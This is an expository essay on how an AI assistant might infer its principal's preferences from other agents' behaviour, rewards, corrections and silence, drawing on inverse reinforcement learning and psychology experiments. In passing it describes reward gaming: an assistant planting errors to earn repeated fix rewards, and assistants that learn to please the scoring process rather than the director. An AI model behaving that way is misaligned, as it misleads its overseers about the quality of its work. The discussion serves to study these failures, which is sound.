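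Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn this into a test that an observer can run in advance. For each action a, let T₁ₐ and T₂ₐ be the two agents' matrices of transition probabilities between states, γ₁ and γ₂ their discount factors, and I the identity matrix. The observer places the blocks I − γ₁T₁ₐ and I − γ₂T₂ₐ side by side and stacks the resulting rows for all the actions. The two policies determine the reward up to a constant if and only if this matrix has rank 2n − 1, where the rank is the number of linearly independent rows and n is the number of states. When the agents differ only in their discount factors, the observer need only check that the matrices Tₐ₁ − Tₐ, stacked for every action a other than a₁, have rank n − 1. With two states, this requires only that some action have different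 transition probabilities from a₁.

The condition was easy to meet in experiments. Cao and colleagues generated a random problem with 10 states and five actions. Their algorithm first used one policy with a discount factor of 0.95, and found rewards that reproduced the behaviour almost perfectly but were wrong. When they added a policy with a discount factor of 0.25, it recovered the true rewards up to a constant, apart from small numerical errors. Rolland and colleagues drew 100 random problems with 18 states and five actions, and all had the required rank of 35. A grid of 100 squares also met the condition when the two agents had the same discount factor but slipped off course at different rates. Rolland and colleagues note that the differences can also come from one expert who adapts as its environment changes. An observer could therefore learn from a single colleague before and after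 a change of duties.

The director may also care about things that no assistant can affect, such as whether the market rises in a given quarter. Such a preference won't change how any of her assistants behave. Rolland and colleagues prove that whenever part of the state evolves independently of the agent's actions and of everything else, no number of experts can determine the reward, even up to a constant.

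Not knowing the exact reward is often harmless. In one experiment by Rolland and colleagues, a random wind pushes an agent around a grid. Watching more experts never fully determined the reward, but after four experts in different wind conditions, any reward that fitted their behaviour was good enough to train an optimal agent for new winds. They also give an exact condition for when this works with two experts: rewards that fit both lead to the best policy in a third environment if and only if watching a third expert there would not narrow down the reward any further. The observer therefore doesn't need to know how the director feels about the market unless the observer gains some influence over the market.

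Prior knowledge can also help identify a reward that observed behaviour alone does not determine. In a model of a firm's investment decisions, observing two experts was not enough to identify the reward, because the firm's productivity partly depends on outside shocks. When Rolland and colleagues assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of sales, existing capital and new investment, observing the same two experts was enough to identify it exactly.

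### What the theorems assume

The two agents must have the same reward function. The observer can partly check this, because agents with different aims will usually behave in ways that fit no common reward. In Cao and colleagues' problem with 10 states and five actions, two policies give 50 equations, and 19 independent ones determine everything that behaviour can determine. The other 31 will generally be inconsistent with those 19 if the agents want different things. But two assistants that both learned to please the scoring process would pass the check, and the observer would learn their common aim exactly and still be wrong about what the director wants.

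The theorems also assume that the agents vary their choices exactly as the entropy bonus implies, and that the observer knows λ. An observer that does not know λ can learn only the ratio of the rewards to λ, so it cannot tell a careless agent with strong preferences from a careful one with weak preferences. Rolland and colleagues acknowledge that people do not follow this idealised model. They show that their results hold for a wider family of bonuses, but leave open whether any of these bonuses describes real behaviour better.

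The observer also needs to know the transition probabilities. If the two agents' circumstances are nearly alike, the equations are nearly redundant, and a small error in an estimated probability can produce a large error in the inferred reward. A colleague with a very similar job would therefore add little in practice, even if the rank condition held. Rolland and colleagues give a safety margin for estimated transition matrices, based on the second smallest singular value of the large matrix, which measures how far it is from losing rank. With five actions and a largest discount factor of 0.9, this value has to be more than 2.85 times the error in the estimates.

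Discount factors are harder to observe than transitions. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (Yao, Pan and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of doctors in an intensive care unit who take patients off ventilators at different speeds. The doctors may share a goal but differ in how much weight they give to immediate improvement, and nobody has a record of their discount factors. Yao and colleagues find that when the assumed discount factors are wrong, either no reward function fits the experts' behaviour or only one does, and it may not be the true one.

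A false fit is the more dangerous result, because nothing alerts the observer to it. Suppose the second assistant discounts at 0.9, but the observer believes it discounts at 0.5. The observer sees the assistant build the archive. At 0.5, R predicts quick reports and R′ predicts the archive, so the observer wrongly rejects R and accepts R′.

Yao and colleagues therefore estimate the discount factors along with the rewards. Adding discount factors to an existing method may assign the same factor to experts whose behaviour shows that their factors differ. One of their two algorithms adds constraints to prevent this. In experiments with more than two experts, a reward could fit everyone's behaviour only if the discount factors fell within a small range. Observing a third or fourth expert can thus help to determine how patient the others are.

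### Choosing what the colleague faces

An observer that can choose the situations other agents face needs fewer of these assumptions. When Amin and Singh's learner can set up any environment, it first pairs off the states and lets the agent choose between staying in one and moving to the other. Each round eliminates half of the candidates for the best state, and a similar series of rounds finds the worst. In each remaining state, the learner then lets the agent choose between staying there and taking a gamble that leads to either the best or the worst state. It worsens the odds each time the agent prefers the gamble and improves them each time the agent prefers to stay. The odds at which the agent switches show where the state lies between the worst and the best.

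One environment can present these choices for many states at once. About 21 environments would be enough for 100 states and an accuracy of one hundredth of the range. Unlike Cao and colleagues, Amin and Singh recover the reward only up to scale, because an agent that always picks the better option doesn't reveal how strongly it prefers that option, but they don't need a model of the agent's mistakes.

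Few observers have that much control, but partial control helps too. Amin and Singh describe an agent in a maze that always takes the shortest path to a square x. It may care only about x, or it may also get a smaller reward from a square y on the way. If the experimenter moves the walls so that x is at least 11 steps away and y at most four, the agent goes to y, which shows that it values y and roughly how much. In tests on mazes of 100 squares, with rewards between 0 and 10, even the most favourable single maze left an average worst error of more than 5.

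### Colleagues who are still learning

So far the observed agents have known what they were doing. A new assistant makes mistakes, and an observer that treats them as deliberate choices will draw the wrong conclusions. How much the observer can learn from a new assistant depends on what it can assume about how that assistant learns.

Abdel Sadek et al. show that an observer can learn the best action, but not the value of the others, if it knows only that the colleague's average loss from choosing worse actions shrinks towards zero. The observer can do well just by assuming that the colleague's last action is best. If rewards are between 0 and 1, its total loss from acting on this guess is at most 1 more than the colleague's. For example, if the colleague loses 15 over 200 reports, an observer facing the same choices loses at most 16.

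The proof of the negative result uses a learner that always takes the same action. For example, an assistant that writes an accurate report every time loses nothing if the director values accurate reports at 1 and everything else at 0, and also loses nothing if she values all reports equally. Its behaviour is the same in both cases, so any guess the observer makes will be wrong by a fixed amount in at least one of them, however long it watches. The observer would learn as little from an early expert as from a slow learner, because the problem is the absence of informative mistakes.

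A colleague that follows the Boltzmann rule with steadily improving estimates does make such mistakes. The observer counts how often the colleague takes each action and infers the actions' relative values from those frequencies. Suppose that on questions where the director is wrong, the colleague writes an accurate report 70% of the time, an agreeable one 20% and a vague one 10%. With β = 1, the accurate report is worth log(0.70/0.20) = 1.25 more than the agreeable one, which is worth log(0.20/0.10) = 0.69 more than the vague one.

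These counts include the colleague's early, ill-informed choices, but those account for a shrinking share of the error if the colleague's estimates improve fast enough. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a bound on the observer's total error. For a typical rate of learning, the bound grows with the square root of the number of steps, apart from a logarithmic factor, so the average error per step shrinks. The bound is weak for actions the colleague rarely takes, and it applies only once the colleague has tried every action at least once.

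Where actions have later consequences, the method recovers each action's long-run value, not its immediate reward. An observer would learn that building the archive is better than not building it, but not whether the archive is a means or an end. To learn that, it would still need to observe a colleague in different circumstances. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also concede that a perfectly Boltzmann-rational learner would have to know the rewards exactly, which makes the rule a doubtful model of people with limited abilities.

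How a colleague's behaviour changes can reveal more than how often it takes each action. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner*, Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli (2020) assume that the learner adjusts its policy at each step in the direction that most increases its expected reward, as many reinforcement learning algorithms do. They also assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. The observer looks for the weights that best explain the successive adjustments.

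Suppose the features are accuracy and agreement, and the director is wrong about the question. If p is the colleague's probability of writing the accurate report, each adjustment changes the logarithm of p/(1 − p) by

learning rate × p(1 − p) × (weight on accuracy − weight on agreement).

If p rises from 50% to 52.5%, its log-odds rise by 0.1. With a learning rate of 1, the weight on accuracy must be 0.4 higher than the weight on agreement. The colleague still gets nearly half of these reports wrong, so its average behaviour would have suggested that accuracy hardly matters.

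Ramponi and colleagues point out that a driver learning a new circuit gets into situations an expert would avoid, and her reactions show which ones are bad. When the learner's policies can't be observed, their method has to estimate them from behaviour, and errors in the estimated policy changes cause a bias that observing more steps does not remove. The method also gets no information from a learner who has stopped improving.

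If the colleague learns from the director's marks, the observer can use these adjustments to infer something about marks it never saw. In the example, the marks must have favoured accurate reports over agreeable ones. The adjustments are better evidence of what the director wants than an expert's settled habits would be, but they are still imperfect because the director's marks can be mistaken.

### Copying the wrong feature

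An observer can also misread what its colleague is responding to. Suppose the colleague phones the accounts department to check its figures whenever a report is going to the board, then attaches a blue cover sheet to the report. The shared folder contains only finished reports, and the list of who received them has a few errors. If the observer searches the folder for a rule that predicts the calls, the blue sheet will be a perfect predictor and the recipient list will not. The observer adopts the rule "phone if there is a blue cover sheet". It then never phones, because the sheet is attached after the call and so its own drafts never have one.

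In this mistake, known as causal confusion, the observer takes something that accompanies an action for its cause. More reports from the same folder would only strengthen the false rule. The observer would have done better with less information. Without the cover sheets, it would have had to use the imperfect list of recipients and would have phoned before most reports to the board.

Inferring a reward instead of copying a rule doesn't necessarily prevent this. "The director likes blue cover sheets" also explains the colleague's behaviour, if the observer believes that a phone call is needed to get one. The observer may then put blue sheets on all its reports and skip the calls. To tell whether the calls or the sheets matter, it has to see one without the other, for example in a week when the office runs out of blue paper. If the colleague keeps phoning that week, the calls were not just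 a way to get the sheets. An observer with some control over the office could run this test itself by hiding the paper.

### Acting and showing

A colleague that is just doing its job chooses actions that serve its aim. If it knows it has an audience, it may also try to teach, which means considering what the observer will conclude from its actions. It may then do things that would otherwise waste effort, such as deliberately picking a question on which the director is wrong.

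Suppose the observer wants to know whether the director likes reports to list all their sources. A colleague includes the list 60% of the time if she does and 30% of the time, from habit, if she doesn't. If the observer starts with a probability of 0.5 that she likes the list, seeing one in the colleague's report raises that probability to 0.67, and seeing none lowers it to 0.36.

One way to model a teacher is to assume that it knows how an observer would interpret its ordinary work, and that it chooses each action with probability proportional to p^k, where p is the probability the observer would assign to the truth after seeing that action. The higher k is, the harder the teacher tries to be clear. With k = 5, a colleague who knows that the director wants lists includes one 95% of the time, and a colleague who knows that she doesn't want them includes one 4% of the time.

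| What the observer sees | Belief that she wants lists, if the colleague was working | Belief that she wants lists, if the colleague was teaching |
|---|---|---|
| A list of sources | 0.67 | 0.96 |
| No list of sources | 0.36 | 0.05 |

An observer can therefore learn far more from a lesson than from ordinary work, as long as it knows which it is watching. If it mistakes ordinary work for a lesson, it will be nearly certain about what the director wants when it has only seen a colleague's habit. Mistaking a lesson for ordinary work can also mislead it, because teachers exaggerate. A colleague may attach a ten-page list of sources to a one-page report to make sure the observer notices them, and the observer may conclude that the director wants ten-page lists.

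## What a reward or correction given to another agent means

To learn from the director's responses to the second assistant's reports, an observer has to know how those responses depend on what she wants (premise 3 of the argument). Suppose she gives the second assistant a bonus for an accurate report that contradicted her. The observer could treat the bonus as a payoff that it might also get by writing such a report, as a message that such reports are right, or as a comparison, meaning only that this report was better than the second assistant's usual work. Each of these interpretations is an observation model, and the observer can draw a different conclusion from the same bonus under each.

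### A payoff to be sought

The payoff reading takes very little reasoning. The observer keeps an estimate of what each action pays in each situation. When it sees another agent take the action, it updates the estimate:

new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × (observed payoff − old estimate).

Psychologists call learning from somebody else's rewards vicarious reinforcement. *Developmental Changes in Learning* describes learning by observation in terms of an observational prediction error, which is the difference between the reward another person gets and the reward the observer expected them to get. People seem to process these errors much as they process errors about their own rewards. In *Shared effects of one's own and others' experiences during reinforcement learning*, participants better remembered items shown at the time of unexpectedly good outcomes, whether they had made the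 choice themselves or watched someone else make it.

Suppose the observer estimates that an accurate but unwelcome report earns a reward of 0.5, and its learning rate is 0.2. When it sees the second assistant receive a reward of 1 for such a report, its estimate rises to 0.6. A second reward of 1 raises it to 0.68, and after ten the estimate is about 0.95. The observer will then write accurate but unwelcome reports without having considered why the principal rewards them.

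Bandura showed in 1965 that seeing someone else's rewards can change what people do without changing what they have learned. He showed children a film of an adult attacking a large doll, with one of three endings. In one, a second adult praised the attacker as "a strong champion", according to Texas Wesleyan University's course text. In another, the attacker was punished, and in the third nothing happened to him. Bandura left each child alone with the doll and gave no instructions. According to a psychology textbook from Macmillan, the children who had seen the punishment were much less likely to copy the attack than those in either other group.

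Next, he offered the children snacks and stickers for each of the adult's actions they could reproduce. Almost all of them then copied what they had seen, regardless of how the film ended. UTEP's *Albert Bandura* concludes that rewards give people a reason to perform a behaviour but are not needed for learning it. An observer that has seen the director punish a colleague for a certain kind of report may therefore still know how to write one, and may do so if the incentives change.

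The children attacked the doll once doing so earned them stickers, as the payoff reading predicts. But the stickers also signaled that the experimenter didn't mind, so a child who had taken the punishment to mean that hitting dolls is wrong might have done the same.

### A message about the act

Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues (2017), in *Social is special*, argue that praise and blame from another person call for a different kind of learning. They distinguish reward, a feature of an experience, from value, a prediction of the rewards an action will lead to. For someone who likes honey, eating it is rewarding, and walking to the shop that sells it has value even though the walk itself isn't rewarding. An animal learning alone has to work out values from rewards, but a teacher who already knows the way to the honey can communicate the value of a step directly by praising it. The learner can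 also adopt the teacher's rewards, as when a child comes to enjoy a food that her parents like.

One of Ho and colleagues' arguments is about what happens when the teacher leaves. They imagine a student, Allen, whose mentor praises him for short, clear sentences but stops reading his work after he graduates. Allen's habit should fade if he wrote clearly only to earn praise, but he has no reason to change if he took the praise as information about good writing. There is some evidence that people learn this way. Children who received stickers or praise for eating a vegetable they disliked were still eating more of it one and three months after the rewards stopped than children who had not been rewarded for eating it. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that much of their evidence is circumstantial, because most experiments on the abilities this learning requires have studied demonstrations and imitation.

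A learner can also use a message to infer what the principal thinks of actions that nobody has taken. In one example, a mother scolds a toddler for climbing onto a chair. The chair would let him reach the kitchen counter, where there is a shiny butcher's knife. Climbing the chair, climbing the counter and playing with the knife form a plan, and the value of the first step depends on the value of the later ones. A toddler who understands this can conclude from one scolding that his mother doesn't want him to play with the knife. A learner that merely associates the scolding with nearby things has no more reason to pick out the knife than the refrigerator.

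The same reasoning could help the observer with the medical-leave question. Suppose the second assistant asks the personnel department for the colleague's file, and the director tells it never to do that again. If the only plausible use of the file was to report the reason for the leave, the observer can infer that the director probably doesn't want that reason reported, before anyone has disclosed anything private. The inference would fail if she was only annoyed that the request had taken up the department's time.

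A learner that treats messages as payoffs can also learn behavior the director doesn't want. Suppose the director gives the second assistant 1 point each time it fixes an error in a shared draft and takes away half a point each time it introduces one. Introducing an error and then fixing it earns half a point, and the assistant can repeat this indefinitely. Researchers call such a loop a positive reward cycle. An observer that reads the points as payoffs will learn to plant errors, while one that reads them as messages will learn what the director meant, which is that errors are bad and fixing them is good.

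Rewards for intermediate steps would be safe if they were a form of potential shaping, because the gains and losses around any loop would cancel out. Ho, Littman and colleagues tested whether people reward in this way in *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*. They asked 39 people to train virtual dogs to walk along a path into a house while staying out of a garden. Each person saw every possible step once and responded on a scale from an uncomfortable shock (−1) to a few delicious treats (+1). One six-step loop took the dog up the path, around and back to where it had started. Of the 39 trainers, 36 gave more reward than punishment along this loop, with an average total of +1.20. A dog that wanted treats would have kept repeating the loop and never entered the house.

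Of the trainers, 92% said that a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four praises to nothing at all, which suggests that they thought a dog could think ahead. Seeing a dog go round in circles may not have changed their rewards either. In *Social is special*, Ho and colleagues describe an experiment in which some of the virtual dogs went back along the path to collect more rewards, and people kept rewarding them. In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues report three further sets of experiments, including one in which people interactively taught several learning algorithms. They again find that people have a strong bias towards using rewards as signals.

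The dog trainers used rewards in different ways, however. In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, Ho and colleagues found two large groups of 17 people each. One group rewarded correct steps and punished incorrect ones. The other rewarded any step that kept the dog on the path, even a step away from the house. A reward from the first group meant the step was correct, but one from the second group meant only that the step was allowed.

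An observer who doesn't know which kind of director it has should therefore be careful about what it infers from praise. Suppose the second assistant's report is equally likely to be the kind the director most wants or merely an acceptable kind, and that half of all directors praise only the best kind while the other half praise anything acceptable. After the praise, the probability that the report was the best kind is 0.5/(0.5 + 0.25), or about 0.67. It would be 1 if the director were known to praise only the best kind.

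### Punishments that do no harm

*Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference* (Sarin, Ho and colleagues, 2021) found that people expect harmless punishments to work as well as harmful ones, provided that the harmless ones communicate something. If punishment worked only as a payoff, harmless punishments should have no effect. The paper also found that people sometimes prefer a harmless punishment to a harmful one. People look for the message in a punishment, and they expect it to teach more when that message is easier to infer. These experiments show what people expect of punishment, which may differ from how well it works.

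These findings matter to an observer because it can learn from another agent's punishment without being punished itself. If the director cuts the second assistant's budget over a false report, the observer keeps its own budget but can learn as much about her preferences as the second assistant does, if it has the same information about the report. The observer might learn more from a red line through the false figure than from the budget cut, because the line shows what she objected to.

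An observer often has less of that information than the message's recipient. The director may write "as we discussed" on a report after a conversation the observer didn't hear. She may also be wrong about what she is praising, for example if the second assistant deceived her about its sources. A punishment depends on the punisher's motives as well as the act, and observers try to infer both together, according to *What people learn from punishment*.

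### Inferring a preference from someone's reactions

Two experiments with the Ultimatum Game tested whether people learn separate payoffs or a preference that explains them. In this game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and if the other rejects the proposal, neither gets anything. Rejecting an unfair offer therefore punishes the proposer at the rejecter's own expense. People often reject offers that give them too little, but seldom those that give them too much.

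The first experiment had 200 participants, recruited online in the United States. They first responded to offers for themselves, then on behalf of another player, called the Teacher, who would receive whatever they accepted. After each decision for the Teacher, they learned whether the Teacher would have preferred to accept or reject. For 100 participants, the Teacher usually wanted to reject offers of 10 or 30 cents out of a dollar, but not offers of 70 or 90 cents. For the other 100, the Teacher usually wanted to reject the 70 and 90 cent offers as well, although these favoured the Teacher. Finally, all participants responded to offers for themselves again.

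Participants whose Teacher objected to getting too much became more likely to reject offers that gave them too much. Their rejection rate rose by about 9 percentage points for offers of 70 cents and 12 points for offers of 90 cents. In the other group, the rates for these offers didn't change significantly. Both groups' rejection rates for offers that gave them too little rose by 12 to 18 points. Neither group changed its response to equal splits, so participants had not simply become more inclined to punish regardless of the offer.

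The researchers compared several models of how participants learned to decide for the Teacher. In the simple reinforcement learning models, a participant learned the value of accepting and rejecting from feedback on particular offers. In the preference model, the participant instead estimated how much the Teacher minded getting less than the proposer and how much the Teacher minded getting more. The preference model fitted participants' choices best. Even a model with fixed preferences and no learning fitted better than all three reinforcement learning models.

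Participants who had inferred a preference should have been able to apply it to offers they had received no feedback on, so a second experiment with 200 new participants withheld feedback on offers of 10 and 90 cents. Participants whose Teacher objected to 70-cent offers also began to reject more 90-cent offers on the Teacher's behalf. When they played for themselves again, they rejected 90-cent offers at a rate about 6 percentage points higher than at the start, but this increase was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06). The evidence that participants worked out what the Teacher wanted is therefore stronger than the evidence that they applied the same preference to offers without feedback when choosing for themselves.

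An observer that serves the director mainly needs to do what these participants did when they decided for the Teacher, and it needn't come to share the director's tastes. However, the participants made the decisions themselves and got feedback on each one, as happens when the director corrects the observer's own reports. The experiments don't show how much they would have learned from watching the Teacher correct somebody else.

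### A judgement relative to usual conduct

So far, the director's response has depended on the report and on what she wants. It may also depend on who wrote the report. A teacher who says "well done" to a beginner for playing a scale without mistakes would not say it to a concert pianist. Feedback is policy-dependent if it depends on how an action compares with what the recipient usually does.

*Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) demonstrated this with another virtual dog, which had to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing any green ones. Bad dogs walked straight across the green squares, alright dogs avoided them but took a detour, and good dogs took the shortest permitted route. The researchers told each participant which kind of dog she had, and the dog behaved accordingly in the first two rounds. In the third round,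 every dog took the detour. Participants rated each step from −50 to 50, and the researchers compared the ratings for the first step of that round.

| What the dog had done before | Mean rating | Median rating |
|---|---|---|
| Crossed the green squares | 9.8 | 24 |
| Taken the detour | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Taken the shortest permitted route | −10.8 | −18 |

The step was the same in all three cases, but people tended to reward it in a dog that had been bad and punish it in the others. MacGlashan and colleagues propose that people's feedback approximates a quantity called the advantage,

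A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s),

where the long-run values Q and V now assume that the agent carries on as usual afterwards. V(s) is therefore the average of Q(s, a) over the actions the agent might take, weighted by how often it takes them. The advantage is therefore positive for an action that is better than the agent's usual conduct, and negative for one that is worse.

The experiment doesn't fit this formula exactly. A dog that always takes the detour has an advantage of 0 when it takes the detour again, but people gave it the lowest average rating. The difference between that rating and the one for the good dog's lapse was not statistically significant. Perhaps the trainers expected a dog to improve and punished it for failing to.

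Policy-dependent feedback can mislead an observer that copies whatever is praised and avoids whatever is criticized. Suppose one kind of report is worth 5 to the director. The second assistant, whose reports are usually worth 2, gets feedback of 5 − 2 = +3 for it, while a third assistant, whose reports are usually worth 8, gets 5 − 8 = −3. An observer whose reports are usually worth 7 may see the +3, copy the second assistant, and lose 2 on every report. Another observer, whose reports are usually worth 3, may see the −3 and avoid a change that would have gained it 2 per report.

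The observer could also draw the wrong conclusion about T and P. If the third assistant's report was accurate and unwelcome but badly argued, the director may have given it −3 by comparison with that assistant's better work. An observer that thinks the −3 was for being accurate and unwelcome will come to believe P.

In principle, the observer could correct for this by adding the value of the assistant's usual work to the feedback. This gives 3 + 2 = 5 for the second assistant and −3 + 8 = 5 for the third. But the observer doesn't know the 2 and the 8. It can see what work each assistant usually does, but how much the director values that work is part of what it is trying to learn.

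A better method is to compare the feedback one assistant gets for different actions. Suppose that T is true and that, when the director is wrong about a question, an accurate report is worth 8 to her and an agreeable one is worth 2. Her feedback then depends on how often the assistant already writes accurate reports.

| Share of accurate reports | Feedback for an accurate report | Feedback for an agreeable report |
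|---|---|---|
| 10% | +5.4 | −0.6 |
| 50% | +3.0 | −3.0 |
| 90% | +0.6 | −5.4 |
| 100% | 0 | −6.0 |

The two kinds of feedback always differ by 6, because V appears in both and cancels. If the observer sees both while the assistant's habits are stable, it can learn how much more the director values accuracy without knowing what the assistant's usual work is worth. The method is less reliable when actions have later consequences. Q(s, a) is the value of an action if the assistant then carries on as usual, so building an archive has little value for an assistant that would never use it, even if the observer would use one every week.

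The observer also has to consider when the feedback was given. MacGlashan and colleagues point out that a trainer can usefully reward a second-best action while the learner is improving and punish the same action later. The director may have praised the second assistant in January for giving a rough estimate instead of none, then criticised it in June for giving a rough estimate when it could have given an exact one. An observer that averages the two responses would conclude that she doesn't care about estimates.

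The habits in question are also the ones the director believes the assistant has. She knows them only from the reports she has read, so she may still be praising the second assistant for work that has long been ordinary for it. In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, trainers judged the ability of a single dog over eight simulated days, and their judgements had an average correlation of 0.93 with its actual performance. However, those trainers watched every step, while the director skims the reports.

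The director gives lavish praise in the top row of the table and none in the bottom row, even though the assistant in the bottom row is doing exactly what the director wants. In the eight-day experiment, real trainers also gave smaller rewards for correct steps as the dog got better.

An observer that reads rewards as payoffs will misunderstand this decline. Suppose early praise has raised its estimate of the value of accurate reports to 4, and the director then gives the improved assistant +1 for another accurate report. With a learning rate of 0.2, the observer's estimate falls to 3.4, even though the +1 was praise.

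MacGlashan and colleagues showed with a robot that rewarding an action can make it less likely. They used TAMER, an earlier method that predicts a trainer's feedback and picks the action with the highest prediction. They gave the robot many rapid rewards for staying still when it saw a ball, then taught it to drive forward when it saw a cylinder. When both were present, it correctly stayed still. They rewarded it once for this, and it drove forward, because the small reward had lowered its prediction for staying still below its prediction for moving. Their own method treats feedback as an estimate of the advantage, which is how much better an action is than the robot's current behaviour, so any reward for an action makes that action more likely. With this method, the robot learned five behaviours in under two minutes each, though one of the researchers did the training and they report no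 figures on how reliably it performed.

### How much rewards, corrections and silence reveal

An observer usually learns more from a correction than from a reward. Suppose there are eight ways to write a report, the director wants one of them, and the observer thinks all eight are equally likely. Identifying the right one takes three bits of information. If the director praises the right version and criticizes any other, praise gives the observer all three bits, but the second assistant has only a one in eight chance of earning it. Criticism rules out one version and gives only 0.19 bits, so the observer gets 0.54 bits on average. If the director instead rewrites a wrong report in the right way and leaves a right one unchanged, the observer gets three bits every time.

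This calculation assumes that the observer understands the correction. If the director strikes out an accurate but gloomy paragraph, she may dislike bad news, or the report may have been too long. She may also correct only the worst fault in a beginner's report and leave the others for later, so the corrected version isn't necessarily what she would want from an expert. A correction also doesn't show how much the mistake mattered, since a changed comma looks much like a changed sales figure on the page. If the director gives larger penalties for worse mistakes, the observer can also learn which ones she minds most.

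Silence is the hardest response to interpret. An observer that seeks payoffs treats it as a payoff of 0. With a learning rate of 0.2, its estimate for accurate reports falls from 0.9 to 0.29 after the director ignores five of them. Ho and colleagues argue in *Social is special* that under the message reading, the absence of feedback "is not, itself, a signal", because nobody has told the learner to raise or lower its estimate. Yet silence was informative in the earlier example, where belief in T fell from 0.5 to 0.18 when the director let an agreeable, false report stand.

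These two claims are compatible, because what silence means depends on how often the director comments on reports she likes and on reports she dislikes. Suppose she criticises 80% of the reports she dislikes and never comments on the ones she likes. She is then silent about every report she likes and 20% of those she dislikes, so her silence multiplies the odds that she liked a report by 5. If she instead praises 80% of the reports she likes and never comments on the others, her silence divides those odds by 5. An observer that thinks both habits equally likely should expect silence 60% of the time whether or not she liked the report, so for that observer a single silence is no signal.

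The observer can learn the director's habits by watching how she treats reports that are clearly good or bad. MacGlashan and colleagues describe an earlier method, SABL, which can learn how often a trainer gives explicit praise or criticism. Once the observer has seen the director praise one report and ignore several obviously bad ones, it can reinterpret her earlier silences as likely disapproval.

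If her feedback is relative to an assistant's usual conduct, her silence about its habits is no evidence of what she wants. When an assistant always writes accurate reports, another one has an advantage of 0 under both T and P, because she already expects it, whether she considers it good (T) or bad (P). The observer will learn far more when this assistant confirms one of her mistaken views, because she will criticise the report under T and praise it under P.

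## Judging the principal's motives along with its preferences

Suppose the director sends one of the second assistant's reports back with a sharp note. The report may have been bad, or she may dislike that assistant, and the observer can't judge either possibility without some view of the other. It can conclude that she objected to the report if it is sure that she is fair, or that she is unfair if it is sure that she had no reason to object. If it is unsure of both, it should change its mind a little about each.

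When the director corrected the agreeable, false report, the observer's belief in T rose from 0.5 to 0.89, but only because the observer assumed she wasn't hostile to the second assistant. Suppose there is a 0.3 chance that she is hostile, in which case she corrects its reports with probability 0.8 whatever they contain. If she isn't hostile, she corrects a report of this kind with probability 0.8 under T and 0.1 under P, as before. The observer now has four hypotheses to weigh, since she may or may not be hostile under each of T and P.

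| Hypothesis | Belief before | Chance of a correction | Product | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T, not hostile | 0.35 | 0.8 | 0.280 | 0.505 |
| T, hostile | 0.15 | 0.8 | 0.120 | 0.216 |
| P, not hostile | 0.35 | 0.1 | 0.035 | 0.063 |
| P, hostile | 0.15 | 0.8 | 0.120 | 0.216 |

Dividing each product by the sum of all four, 0.555, gives the last column. Belief in T is now 0.72 instead of 0.89, and belief in hostility has risen from 0.30 to 0.43. Belief in T will rise to 0.89 if the observer later learns that the director has always liked the second assistant, and fall back to 0.5 if it learns that she can't stand it.

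More corrections of the same kind hardly help if her hostility is a settled attitude. A second one raises belief in T to 0.76, and further ones can never raise it above 0.77, because a hostile director who wants agreement would make these corrections just as often as a director who wants accuracy.

Reports that nobody could object to are more useful. Suppose a non-hostile director would correct an accurate and agreeable report with probability 0.05 under both T and P. When the observer took her fairness for granted, it could learn nothing about T and P from her response to such a report. Now that it allows for hostility, if she lets one stand after the first correction, its belief in hostility falls to 0.14 and its belief in T rises to 0.84. If she corrects that report too, its belief in hostility rises to 0.92 and its belief in T falls to 0.53.

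Hostility can also change how the second assistant behaves. *Divided We Act* (Dimant, Gelfand and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 2,400 people in which participants divided money between political opponents, and partisan onlookers could punish them for divisions made in public. The more polarised the onlookers were, the less equal the public divisions became, because participants correctly expected to be punished even if they were fair. Likewise, an assistant that expects to be corrected whatever it writes has less reason to write what the director wants, so the observer can learn less about her from its behaviour.

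### Working back from a penalty

Radkani, Tenenbaum and Saxe, cognitive scientists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), give a more general model of these inferences in the 2025 paper *What people learn from punishment*. An observer in this model imagines how an authority chooses a penalty, then works back from the penalty to the reasons for it. The imagined authority considers three consequences of each penalty p:

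value of p = α_self × U_self(p) + α_target × U_target(p) + α_justice × U_justice(p),

leaving out some constants that put the terms on a common scale. U_self is what the authority itself gains or loses. U_target is the harm to the person it punishes, which is negative for any punishment and zero for doing nothing. U_justice is highest when the harm is in proportion to the wrong, and it falls as the penalty becomes too lenient or too harsh.

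The weights are the authority's motives. A selfish authority has a high α_self. An authority that wants to protect the target has a positive α_target, one that wants to hurt the target has a negative α_target, and an impartial one has a value near zero. A high α_justice means that the authority cares about proportion. It chooses among penalties by the Boltzmann rule, and the observer applies Bayes' rule to the wrongness of the act and all three weights at once:

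Pr(wrongness, α | p) ∝ Pr(p | wrongness, α) × Pr(wrongness, α).

Wrongness affects the authority's choice only through U_justice, so if an authority doesn't care about proportion, we can't learn anything about the act from its penalties. For example, suppose the director can ignore a report, strike out a paragraph, or take the second assistant off the project, which do harm of 0, 0.5 and 1 respectively. Let U_justice be minus the distance between the harm and the report's wrongness, which also ranges from 0 to 1, and let β = 1. The director herself gains and loses nothing.

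| Director | Report | Ignores it | Strikes out a paragraph | Takes the assistant off the project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair (α_justice = 4, α_target = 0) | Harmless (0) | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Fair (α_justice = 4, α_target = 0) | Very bad (1) | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.87 |
| Hostile (α_justice = 0, α_target = −3) | Either | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.79 |

A fair director is about 55 times as likely to take the assistant off the project for a very bad report as for a harmless one, while a hostile director is equally likely to do it for either. Real authorities may not decide this way, but the model only has to describe how observers think they decide.

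### Punishment in invented societies

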